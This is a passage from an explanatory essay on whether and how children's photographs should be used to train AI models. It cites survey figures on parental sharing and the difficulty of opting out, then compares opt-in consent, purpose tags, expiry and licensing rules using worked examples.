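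A University of Southampton survey of more than 1,000 British parents found that 45% posted pictures of their children on social media, according to CARE's *Children at risk of online harm from parents sharing photos, study finds* (2025). This figure is probably lower than the one from the Irish and French survey because that survey also counted private messages. One in six of the British parents said their child had suffered harm as a result, but the survey relied on the parents' own judgement of the cause.

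Parents also worry more about AI than teenagers do. In Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026), at least 84% of parents were concerned about each AI risk in the survey, including data misuse, compared with 56% to 72% of teenagers. A parent may therefore refuse consent when the teenager would give it, which is another reason to ask teenagers themselves.

People who do object can find it hard to opt out. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects complaints from social media, including one from someone whose opt-out request the company answered by demanding screenshots to prove that its AI models had their personal information. Ana could hardly provide such proof for a picture that a model had not memorised.

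### The cost of leaving pictures out

Leaving out one picture has almost no effect on a model, but leaving out nearly all pictures of children can make it worse. For example, Creţu and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data were worse at depicting young children. An image-description tool for blind users could have a similar problem if its training data included few pictures of toddlers.

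Excluding more data from some groups than from others can also distort a model. Solove and Hartzog warn that if Europe blocked scraping and the United States did not, models would learn mainly from American data. They add that a complete ban would favour large platforms, which already have their users' pictures. Opt-in consent could cause a similar imbalance if families in some countries or income groups agreed more often than others.

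Some protective tools also need real pictures. Forgery detectors like those tested on *So-Fake* must be trained on authentic photographs, and child detectors on pictures of children. But consent is more practical for these tools than for a web-scale dataset. Caetano and colleagues tested their detector on 1,364 selected pictures, and a team could realistically ask that many families for consent, or pay for new photographs with a signed release. Training a detector takes more pictures than testing one and so would cost more, but developers could share a collection with controlled access.

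Even if every family had agreed, the developer of an image generator would still have to keep children's pictures apart from adult sexual material.

### Four rules compared

The proposed rules differ mainly in who has to act and when. Opt-in consent would keep identifiable children out of training unless a parent, or an older child, agreed. A purpose tag lists the allowed uses in the file's metadata. Expiry would end a permission after a set time or when the child turns 18. A developer could also avoid scraping by training on licensed pictures or on synthetic ones generated by another model.

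| Rule | Birthday picture | Clinical picture | News picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for children | Excluded unless her father agreed; Ana decides as an adult | No change, because Lapine was an adult | Excluded unless his family agreed |
| Purpose tag | Excluded if the father had added a tag and developers obeyed it | Excluded if the surgeon had tagged the file and nobody removed the tag | Depends on the newspaper's choice |
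| Expiry | Any permission ends by 2025 | No change, because there was no permission to expire | No change unless someone had given permission |
| Licensed pictures only | Excluded unless the father sold it | Excluded if the seller had to show a patient release | Possibly included, if the newspaper sold it |

Opt-in gives Ana and the boy the most protection, and Lee and colleagues also favour an opt-in approach for data owners generally. It would remove many group pictures. If a class photograph shows 25 children and each family independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is

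0.9²⁵ ≈ 7%.

Schools could crop or blur the other people in a picture, though blurring would make it less useful. A developer would have to identify children before excluding them, and detectors miss some, so it would be safer to also exclude whole sources, such as school websites and family blogs, until someone opts in.

Purpose tags could help Lapine because they can stay with a file when it leaks. The copyright fields in CommonPool show that metadata can survive scraping, but also that the curators didn't act on it. Tags are easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy them and many websites delete metadata on upload. They work best if a missing tag doesn't count as permission.

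Schools already use a form of expiry for consent. In *Why We Opt Our Kids Out of Online Photos*, Furze (2026) recalls that when he was a school leader in Australia, he sent out media consent forms at enrolment and again at the start of each year. A rule could likewise require developers to renew their permissions before each major training run. Ana could then decide for herself once she turned 18, but only if the developer had kept a way to reach her.

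Licensing gives developers a record of where each picture came from, but the seller usually owns only the copyright. The newspaper could sell the picture of the injured boy without asking him, so a licence should require a separate release from the person shown, as many stock photo agencies already do. Synthetic pictures avoid showing Ana or the boy directly, but if the model that produced them was trained on scraped photographs, the developer would still be relying on pictures of people who never agreed.
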